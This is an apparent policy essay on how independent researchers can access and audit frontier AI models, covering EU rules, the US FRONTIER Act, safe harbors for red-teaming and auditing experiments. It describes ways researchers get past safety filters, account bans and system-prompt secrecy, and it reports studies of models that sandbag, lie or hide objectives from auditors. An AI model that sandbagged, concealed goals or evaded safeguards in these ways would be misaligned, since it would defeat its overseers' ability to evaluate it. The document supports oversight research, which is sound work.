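In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the deep access in the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). It pointed to METR's test of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. The institute also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions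 of a model without its safeguards, because testers who see only the finished product may underestimate what the underlying model can do.

Uuk found the draft's rules on independence too weak. They mainly covered contracts and left out research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards, which are ties that many academics are likely to have. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests from the past five years.

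His remedy would at first have been more lenient than the draft. Until August 2028, evaluators could have come straight from AI companies, because so few other people are qualified. After that, the Commission would have excluded anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. He also proposed barring evaluators from joining a model provider for a year after their appointment. That seems a sensible trade, since in a small field the prospect of a job may influence an evaluator more than a past job does.

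As Uuk asked, the final regulation requires experts to declare their interests and includes a power to end the appointment of an expert who is no longer independent. It does not ban experts from joining a provider afterwards, and the other ties remain factors for the Commission to weigh.

He also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and to let civil-society groups and independent researchers submit evidence during proceedings, as third parties can in EU competition cases. The final text requires neither. The Commission could therefore evaluate a model with employee-level access and tell the public very little about what it found. Other scientists could not then check the work, and such checks are one of the main reasons for wanting outside research.

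### The American bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would rely on private assessors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the largest of them would face the most scrutiny.

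| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | None required, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

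The licensed organisations are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. An IVO would judge whether a company's safety framework, and the way the company runs it, are good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor would check whether the company does what the framework promises. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors it intends to use, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence or its methods became obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified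 the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This rule would give an IVO a reason to report problems. In return, it would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed.

An IVO could see unredacted records, question staff, examine systems and obtain any other information "reasonably necessary" for its work. The clause does not mention weights, so an IVO would have to show that its assessment reasonably required inspecting them. The Commission's regulation names weights expressly, which makes it harder for a company to dispute access to them. A company could impose security rules on the IVO only if it tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. A company that denied access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

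The public would learn more under the bill than under the EU regulation. Each IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the company at least every six months, and the company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials could challenge excessive redactions, but outsiders would find this harder because the bill exempts the reports and supporting material held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. If an IVO concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and for renewable periods of up to 90 days under a final order.

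The sponsors evidently expect independence to be a problem. This is a real risk, because each company would hire its own IVO from among those with a licence. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, regards competition among verifiers as a strength of the bill. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are of the AI industry. The Comptroller General would also recommend changes in law or policy to protect that independence, but could not discipline an IVO.

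The bill covers a narrow set of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. A model that gave Black patients worse medical advice would fall outside this definition, however many patients it affected. The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include harm to public health and fundamental rights.

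States could not easily fill the gap. The bill would stop them from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The ban expressly covers state rules that make a developer open its model, weights, training data, source code or test results to outside assessors. California could not, for example, give university scientists a right to test how useful a model is to bioterrorists. It might still be able to give researchers who study racial bias access to models, since the ban concerns catastrophic risk, but a developer would probably challenge such a law in court.

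The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the state measures this clause targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promises developers one national standard in place of a "patchwork". *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the pre-emption controversial and objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

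### A proposal for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the fullest argument for private auditors. It argues that publishing more information cannot make AI companies trustworthy, because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Other industries deal with this by letting independent auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems.

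Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview a company's staff and examine its model internals, training processes, governance records and allocation of computing power. To limit leaks, the company could show the most sensitive items only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. The audits they propose would cover more than the FRONTIER Act does, including everyday errors such as false medical information and social effects such as addiction to AI.

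They also grade audits by how much confidence each one justifies. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and a view of the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do a level 3 or 4 audit. So even a small group of trusted insiders cannot yet be sure that a company is showing them everything that matters.

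Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical skill. It would be modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, and the government would approve its standards. They also ask for safe harbors for good-faith safety research, so they do not treat audits as a substitute for all other outside work. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and that would probably gain business from the plan. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it does not refute the argument about confidential information.

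### How an academic could get in

Academics can gain access through the European route if the Commission selects them. They can apply to join the scientific panel or answer a call for experts, and the rules do not exclude university staff. Panel membership also eases the funding problem, because members receive pay for tasks that the AI Office requests, according to the panel's founding regulation on EUR-Lex.

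But she would not control the research question. Suppose she suspects that a model gives Black patients worse advice. As a panel member, she would have to persuade a majority of her colleagues to issue an alert. The AI Office would then have to choose to evaluate the model, and the Commission would have to appoint her as one of the experts. Even then, her duty of confidentiality would prevent her from publishing much of what she saw. If she is not on the panel, she can use a complaints tool that Gao describes, through which anyone can report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's exclusive authority, but the Commission would carry out any investigation.

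The FRONTIER Act contains no provision on academic or civil-society researchers and gives them no access to the models, though they could still take part in several other roles. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, credits researchers and civil-society advocates with helping to improve the draft.

| Role | Who decides | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a US expert panel | The Under Secretary, who sets the procedures for forming panels | Advise on granting and revoking IVO licences |
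| Head of a university-based IVO | The Under Secretary grants the licence, and a developer hires the IVO | Assess how that developer handles catastrophic risk |
| Subcontractor to an IVO | The IVO hires her organisation, after a developer has hired the IVO | Carry out the part of the assessment that the IVO assigns |
| Yearly compliance auditor | The developer | Check whether the developer follows its own framework |

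Subcontracting is the most realistic of these options for a specialist. A virology laboratory could test whether a model helps with dangerous experiments without judging the developer's entire risk management system. The laboratory would have to follow the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO. The developer would choose the IVO, so if it disliked the laboratory's earlier work, it could hire an IVO that did not use the laboratory, and the bill would not require it to explain why.

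Universities might also struggle to meet the independence test. An IVO must disclose its funding sources and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Its subcontractors must satisfy conflict-of-interest rules, which the Under Secretary would write within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Counting research grants or free computing from AI companies as a conflict could exclude many of the departments best able to do the work, but ignoring such support would let a company fund a laboratory that later helped assess that company.

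## The case for protecting researchers from penalties without compelling access

A scientist without a seat on an expert panel or a contract with an auditor can still test a model as a customer, but companies' terms of service forbid many of the most useful tests. For example, to find out whether a teenager in distress could get a chatbot to describe methods of self-harm, she has to ask for those methods herself. Usage policies generally prohibit such requests and rarely make clear when research is an exception. She therefore risks losing her account or facing a lawsuit, perhaps under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against accessing computers without authorisation.

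A safe harbor would remove these penalties without opening the model any further.

### The rules in early 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models. It checked whether each company promised researchers legal protection and how the company treated customers it accused of breaking its rules.

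| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it acts | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

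The partial safe harbors differed in what they protected and promised. Anthropic and Meta covered mainly traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and both kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere let people deliberately attack its model if they reported any output that broke its rules, but it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI offered the broadest protection because it had just widened its policy after reading a draft of the paper.

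Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They withhold most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so nobody else can judge how often this happened or whether the companies had good reason. In the one case they describe, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, ran copyright tests on Midjourney's image generator with the scientist Gary Marcus, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. In its terms, Midjourney warned anyone whose deliberate infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

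Fear of penalties may hold back more research than the penalties do. In informal conversations, the paper's authors and their colleagues described researchers who wait to see what happens to the first person to try a method, or who share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Some may test a model's text when its images would reveal more, because text seems less likely to cause trouble. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Many of the people in these conversations were campaigning for a change, and all had chosen to do safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone the risk had deterred entirely. The paper's authors also concede that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

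### Two safe harbors

In March 2024 the group published an open letter asking AI companies for legal and technical protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a proposal to Congress that the Federation of American Scientists published that June.

A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research. In return, the researcher must obey the law and follow a vulnerability disclosure policy, a kind of rulebook that computer security researchers already use. The policy typically sets when she must report a flaw to the company and how long she must then wait to publish. It also requires her to protect users' privacy and sets stricter terms for the most dangerous findings. In a dispute, she must be able to justify her conduct in court. Longpre and colleagues consider it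 most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith.

A company can give up its own right to sue researchers, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from charging them. In some countries, deliberately generating certain images can be a crime, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues want governments to address this through legislation or a policy statement. The US Department of Justice issued such a statement in 2022, telling prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

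A technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account. The announcement of the letter by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, explains why she needs this as well: a company that has promised not to sue can still suspend her or restrict how many queries she sends. The difficulty is that a company's monitoring software may not be able to tell her from someone who wants the forbidden answer for its own sake. One solution is to let trusted organisations vouch for their own researchers. Longpre and colleagues also sketch a procedure that leaves most of the checking until something goes wrong:

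1. The researcher registers her project with the company. She gives her affiliation, her timetable and the forbidden topics she intends to test.
2. If the company's systems flag her account, its staff look for a registration. If they find none, they may suspend her.
3. If they find one, they check that she belongs to a recognised research institution, that her prompts fit the registered plan, and that she has followed the disclosure rules.
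4. If the company still has concerns, it may suspend the account and give its reasons to her institution. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who has to decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

### The proposal to Congress

The letter asked for voluntary promises. Three months later, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to put a safe harbor into law by adding it to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Section 9 of that bill already contained a safe harbor for research on social media, but they thought its wording probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API.

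Klyman and colleagues also wanted the government to reward people who find safety flaws. Congress had told the Department of Defense to run a "bug bounty" programme that pays people for reporting flaws in the AI models the department was adopting. The programme covered only security vulnerabilities, and the clause they drafted would extend it to "unsafe model behaviors". A bounty gives researchers a reason to report a flaw, but it does little for those whose subject falls outside the programme.

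### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also asked for relief from US copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, but getting a model to produce racist advice is not obviously a test of its security, so in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to cover research on bias in generative AI. Other supporters, including a group of academics and the bug-bounty company HackerOne, wanted it to cover all research on "trustworthiness", such as tests of whether a model infringes copyright or produces sexual images.

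In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters of an exemption argued that fear of losing their accounts and of legal liability had led researchers to decline projects. They also said the researchers' tests copied little or none of the software and helped companies correct it. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research, and NTIA, which the Office must consult, supported an exemption.

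The opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, so a broad exemption could let people break the locks on films. A group of copyright owners complained that the petitioners had not identified any lock they needed to bypass. In their view, the research was stopped by the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office has no power to change. They also thought it was too early to make new law on AI in this way while legislators were still working on the subject.

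In October 2024 the Register advised the Librarian to refuse, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, and that section 1201 probably did not apply to what the researchers did. She considered three kinds of barrier.

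| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that the company can close | Open a new account or borrow a colleague's | The user enters valid login details. Most federal trial courts do not count this as bypassing a lock, even if the user lacks permission |
| Limits on how fast a user can send queries | Add delays, or send queries from several internet addresses | The limit does not work as a lock on the software, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to add delays |
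| Safety filters and safety training | Word a prompt so that the model answers anyway | Countless ordinary prompts get through the same filters, and the system appears to process these prompts like any others |

The Register also found no example of research abandoned because of section 1201. One team had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts to bypass its safeguards led to suspension, but the team did not say that the law had deterred it. Southen had opened two more Midjourney accounts after his bans and completed his project, and there was no sign that the company had threatened him under section 1201. The Register thought an exemption might even do harm by implying that any research outside it was illegal.

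NTIA disagreed with her about one technique. Companies often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. In NTIA's view, a researcher who tricks the model into revealing its system prompt does bypass a lock.

Although the Copyright Office refused the exemption, its reasoning was better news for most researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the finding that common research techniques do not in themselves violate section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, who denied that the decision was a judgement on the policy behind the research. The finding does not fully protect researchers, because the Register relied on what she called a limited record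 and a court could take a different view. Klyman and colleagues had also warned that, even with an exemption, researchers would still be exposed to other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act, and she invited researchers to come back if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their work. They had until 24 August 2026 to petition in the next round. The Office has sorted the new requests into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) mentions only one of their subjects, repair, so it is unclear whether a request about AI research is pending. Exemptions renewed in this round will start in October 2027, and any new ones probably will too.

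### What companies have changed

OpenAI made the clearest concession. In January 2024, before the open letter appeared, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but found its scope ambiguous. Midjourney had become stricter after Southen published his first results, banning attempts to violate intellectual property rights and threatening offenders with legal action or a permanent ban. The Register thought the threat vague and saw no sign that it was aimed at Southen in particular, but a researcher who repeated his tests would have reason to worry.

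According to Klyman and colleagues, some companies supported a safe harbor by June 2024, but several had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

The terms in force in November 2025 still ruled out a lot of research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five companies prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails or getting around a ban. A researcher who opens a second account after a suspension may therefore break her contract, even though the Copyright Office doubts that she violates section 1201. The comparison covers only one date, so it does not show how much each company's terms had changed since 2024. None of its 15 categories covers promises to researchers, so a safe harbor such as OpenAI's could exist alongside the prohibitions.

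Many of the restrictions affect people who use a model as a research tool and have no wish to attack it:

- OpenAI did not allow anyone to use its services to predict whether a person would commit a crime solely from personal traits or profiling. This could affect studies that look for warning signs of violence in online posts.
- OpenAI also required its own review and approval for national security uses, but the study found no direct link for requesting them. Academics with military funding might have to choose another model.
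- Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Social scientists often measure emotion in text, for example to study loneliness or political attitudes.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted the use of a model to impersonate a human. Some psychology experiments depend on participants not knowing whether they are talking to a person.

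Some of these rules protect the public from surveillance and fraud, so companies have good reason to keep them for ordinary customers. The study's proposed "Research Use" addendum would make an exception for research, modelled on existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets. This could help a psychologist more than a safe harbor for safety testing would, because she is not looking for flaws in the model and might not meet the safe harbor's definition of good-faith research. Researchers would still depend on each company to adopt the addendum. The study included no interviews with affected researchers, so it identifies work that the terms could block but not how often they block it.

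### The argument for stopping at protection

Most people who campaign for safe harbors want more than protection from penalties. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbors "minimum and fundamental protections", and Klyman and colleagues would also require AI companies to share data with researchers. But a legislature could accept the argument about penalties and still have some good reasons to reject compulsory access.

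Protection would cost companies little. They would not have to build a research interface or hand over records, and a promise not to sue can fit on a page. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor the petitioners in the copyright case pointed to an AI company that had sued a good-faith researcher, so companies would be giving up an option they seem hardly to use. For the same reason, the promise might help researchers less than it sounds. Protecting researchers' accounts would be more useful but would cost more, because someone has to review flagged accounts and hear appeals. When the Register considered letting researchers use company servers without permission, she also raised the concern that answering large numbers of queries uses a lot of computing, and that the expense could affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

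A legal safe harbor also doesn't require anyone to vet researchers. It depends on what a person does, so a journalist, a student or an artist can rely on it without applying to anyone or belonging to a research organisation. The technical safe harbor loses some of this advantage because the procedure that Longpre and colleagues sketch includes a check on whether a researcher belongs to a recognised institution. Southen, whose suspensions are their main example, might not have passed it. A company could fix this by accepting independent researchers with a record of responsible disclosure, but it would then have to judge their records.

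Finally, protection does not require a company to reveal its weights, training data or source code, because researchers work with the product that the public already uses. This removes most of the trade-secret objection, but outsiders have extracted training data and system prompts by prompting models. Longpre and colleagues admit that companies will worry about this. Disclosure policies often restrict what researchers may publish, but they become harder to enforce as more people take part.

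### What protection leaves closed

The value of a safe harbor depends on what a researcher wants to know. The scientist who is testing whether models give advice on self-harm would gain a lot, because her main problem is that the terms forbid her prompts. A doctor who compares a model's advice to Black and white patients may break no rule. She lacks the model's probabilities, a version that stays the same for the length of her study, and perhaps records of real conversations, and a safe harbor would give her none of these. The academics in the copyright case complained that companies had withdrawn probabilities they used to supply and had changed models without notice while researchers were testing them, and a safe harbor would not prevent either practice.

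Longpre and colleagues reply that protection has to come first. Deeper or cheaper access is of limited use to a researcher who can lose her account for what she finds. This is a good argument for adopting a safe harbor soon, but it does not show that a legislature should do nothing more.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary protection, and those least willing to face criticism are the least likely to offer it. A statute would solve this for lawsuits by giving researchers a defence in court, but protecting their accounts is harder. A law that forbids a company to suspend a researcher forces the company to keep serving someone it would rather turn away, which is a mild form of compelled access. The law could limit this burden by banning only retaliation. A company could still restrict or withdraw its service for everyone, but it could not close an account because of what the owner had tested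 in good faith or published. Courts would then have to determine the company's motive, which is difficult because companies rarely explain suspensions.

### People who only claim to be researchers

A criminal who wants help with malware could claim to be testing the model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues answer that a legal safe harbor protects only people who met its conditions, and that a court can check this afterwards. Someone who used the malware or never reported the flaw would have no defence. The company could still suspend the criminal's account immediately, because a promise not to sue does not affect its power to suspend.

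This answer works less well for the technical safe harbor, which restricts that power. Finding bad faith later does little good if a model has already given someone dangerous instructions. Advance registration would deter most impostors, since they would have to name an institution that would vouch for them, but a determined one could steal a researcher's credentials or misuse a real affiliation.

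Publishing a method for breaking a model's safeguards can help people who would never have found it themselves, which is why disclosure policies make researchers wait. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Longpre and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the risk of misuse, but say that the trade-off needs more empirical study. Until there is better evidence, the conditions for protection could vary with the danger. A company might reasonably insist on registration before anyone tests whether a model will help to make a biological weapon. For tests of racial bias or copied images, a check after something has gone wrong seems enough.

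## How much access independent research needs

A statutory right of access would add little to a safe harbor if researchers could answer the important questions with the access an ordinary customer has. Google made a similar argument in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example.

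### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues, who called Google's claim unsubstantiated, set out the opposing view in 2024. They argue, among other things, that a developer who learns an auditor's test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Different audit techniques require different levels of access. An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can run standard test sets and look for harmful answers by trial and error. The probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs help her guide that search. Gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly, let a computer search much more efficiently. With access to the weights and intermediate computations, she can study the mechanism behind a behaviour, and by fine-tuning the model she can look for dormant harmful abilities.

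This list shows which techniques each level of access makes possible, but some of those techniques may help an auditor only a little. Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not measure how much audits improve with deeper access.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues did measure it, in November 2026. Their simulated auditor was a "probe", a small neural network that receives information about a model and gives a verdict. They varied three resources together:

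- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's answer, or also its raw score or word probabilities, or also its hidden layers. These are the intermediate stages of the computation, and the team added them one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data.** The probe could learn from few or many queries.
- **Computing.** The probe itself could be small or large.

For each combination, researchers trained a probe 64 times, using different data and random starting points, and tested it on cases outside its training data. Comparing two combinations that score equally well shows how much of one resource makes up for a shortage of another.

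| Task | Models under audit | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 open language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women it would approve for a loan. The team varied this gap by rewarding or penalising it during training. They trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers and used 253 new ones for the final test. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and extra queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, probably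 because both averages come from the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

The same reasoning applies to the test of ChatGPT Health, which could not determine whether race affected the product's advice. Testing more cases would have reduced that uncertainty without access to the model's internals. However, output probabilities may be more useful for studying a chatbot than for studying these classifiers, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same input.

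The simulated developer cheated by substituting the classifier's response to a similar input, one that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it would rate a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other resources, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

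Access was therefore essential, but even with those gains the average was only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. That average includes probes that had just one query per model and did little better than chance. The simulated developer was also fairly careless. When the auditor could see hidden layers, the developer handed over real layers from the wrong input instead of trying to forge layers that fitted the query, which a determined company might do.

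The third task, on lies, used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Each model had about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts, and the team kept 30% of the statements for the final test. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

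The scores below are averages for the largest probe. Each level of access includes everything to its left.

| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | Word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
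| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. So an auditor looking for this kind of lie would gain a lot from access to one hidden layer and very little from access to the rest.

### Trading one resource for another

Suppose an auditor uses a probe to detect lies in Mistral's replies, and the company lets her see word probabilities but no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, her probe scores 0.883. A second auditor, who can see one hidden layer, scores 0.884 with 180 transcripts. Word probabilities give weak clues about whether a reply is a lie, and the first auditor makes up for this by collecting about 17 times as many transcripts.

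Whether more transcripts can make up for less access to a model's internals depends on the model. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts with probabilities did about as well as 100 with one hidden layer. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 did worse than 100 with the layer, so more transcripts could not make up for the missing layer within the limits of the experiment. The number needed is also hard to know in advance, because someone has to test the model at every level of access to find it. A regulator that wants to let companies offer queries in place of internals would therefore first have to examine the internals, or have someone it trusts do so.

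The high scores also apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on three other kinds. In one, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model deliberately picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Across these three kinds, probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the original kind. On the multiple-choice lies, they did no better than guessing for Llama and Mistral, and the Llama probe did better with word probabilities alone (0.57) than with full access (0.49). The full-access Llama probe had probably learned details of the training examples, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. An auditor cannot assume a deceptive model will lie in a way she has already studied, so these results support access to internals less strongly than the table suggests.

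### Searching for something hidden

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and co-authors, studied this situation by having teams investigate a model with a concealed objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team limited to API access did not.

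The game is direct evidence that deeper access can matter, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the losing team as the one denied access to data. If the training data contained the decisive clue, the game supports a right to search training data more than a right to inspect weights. With only a few teams, the game also cannot separate the effect of access from the teams' skill.

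A larger experiment suggests the opposite. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts.

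The three tools with the highest success rates (58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%) all worked from the model's outputs. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and gave the agent the replies. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One internal tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

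AuditBench is good evidence that more access does not always help an auditor, but weaker evidence that researchers can manage with a public API. The agent often made poor use of its tools, including some that had produced accurate clues when the team tested them separately, and a human specialist might have done better. The best tools also needed more than a chat window. One gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format, and another set the first words of its reply. A company can leave such options out of its API. Even these tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training against confession.

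A model can also hide an ability by sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team try to identify them. After 160 hours of studying transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. Its internal probes flagged a sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms about harmless ones.

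The team did somewhat better once it could train the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought every sandbagging model back to full performance, but it sometimes improved an honest model too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to a regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do than to someone trying to prove deceit. The most useful access in this game was fine-tuning, which an API can allow without giving researchers a copy of the model.

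### How testers miss dangers

Charnock and colleagues explain how an evaluator can conclude that a model is safe because she lacked the means to find the danger. Several restrictions can cause this, and they add up:

- The finished product's safeguards hide an ability that someone who got past them could use.
- Limits on the number of queries leave her with too few results to draw a firm conclusion.
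- She doesn't know the standing instructions that the company gives the model, so she cannot tell whether it was unable to answer or had orders not to.
- She has too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and relies on existing tests that find only obvious faults.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Academics who study a released model have plenty of time, but they usually face the other three restrictions, and the public is already using the model.

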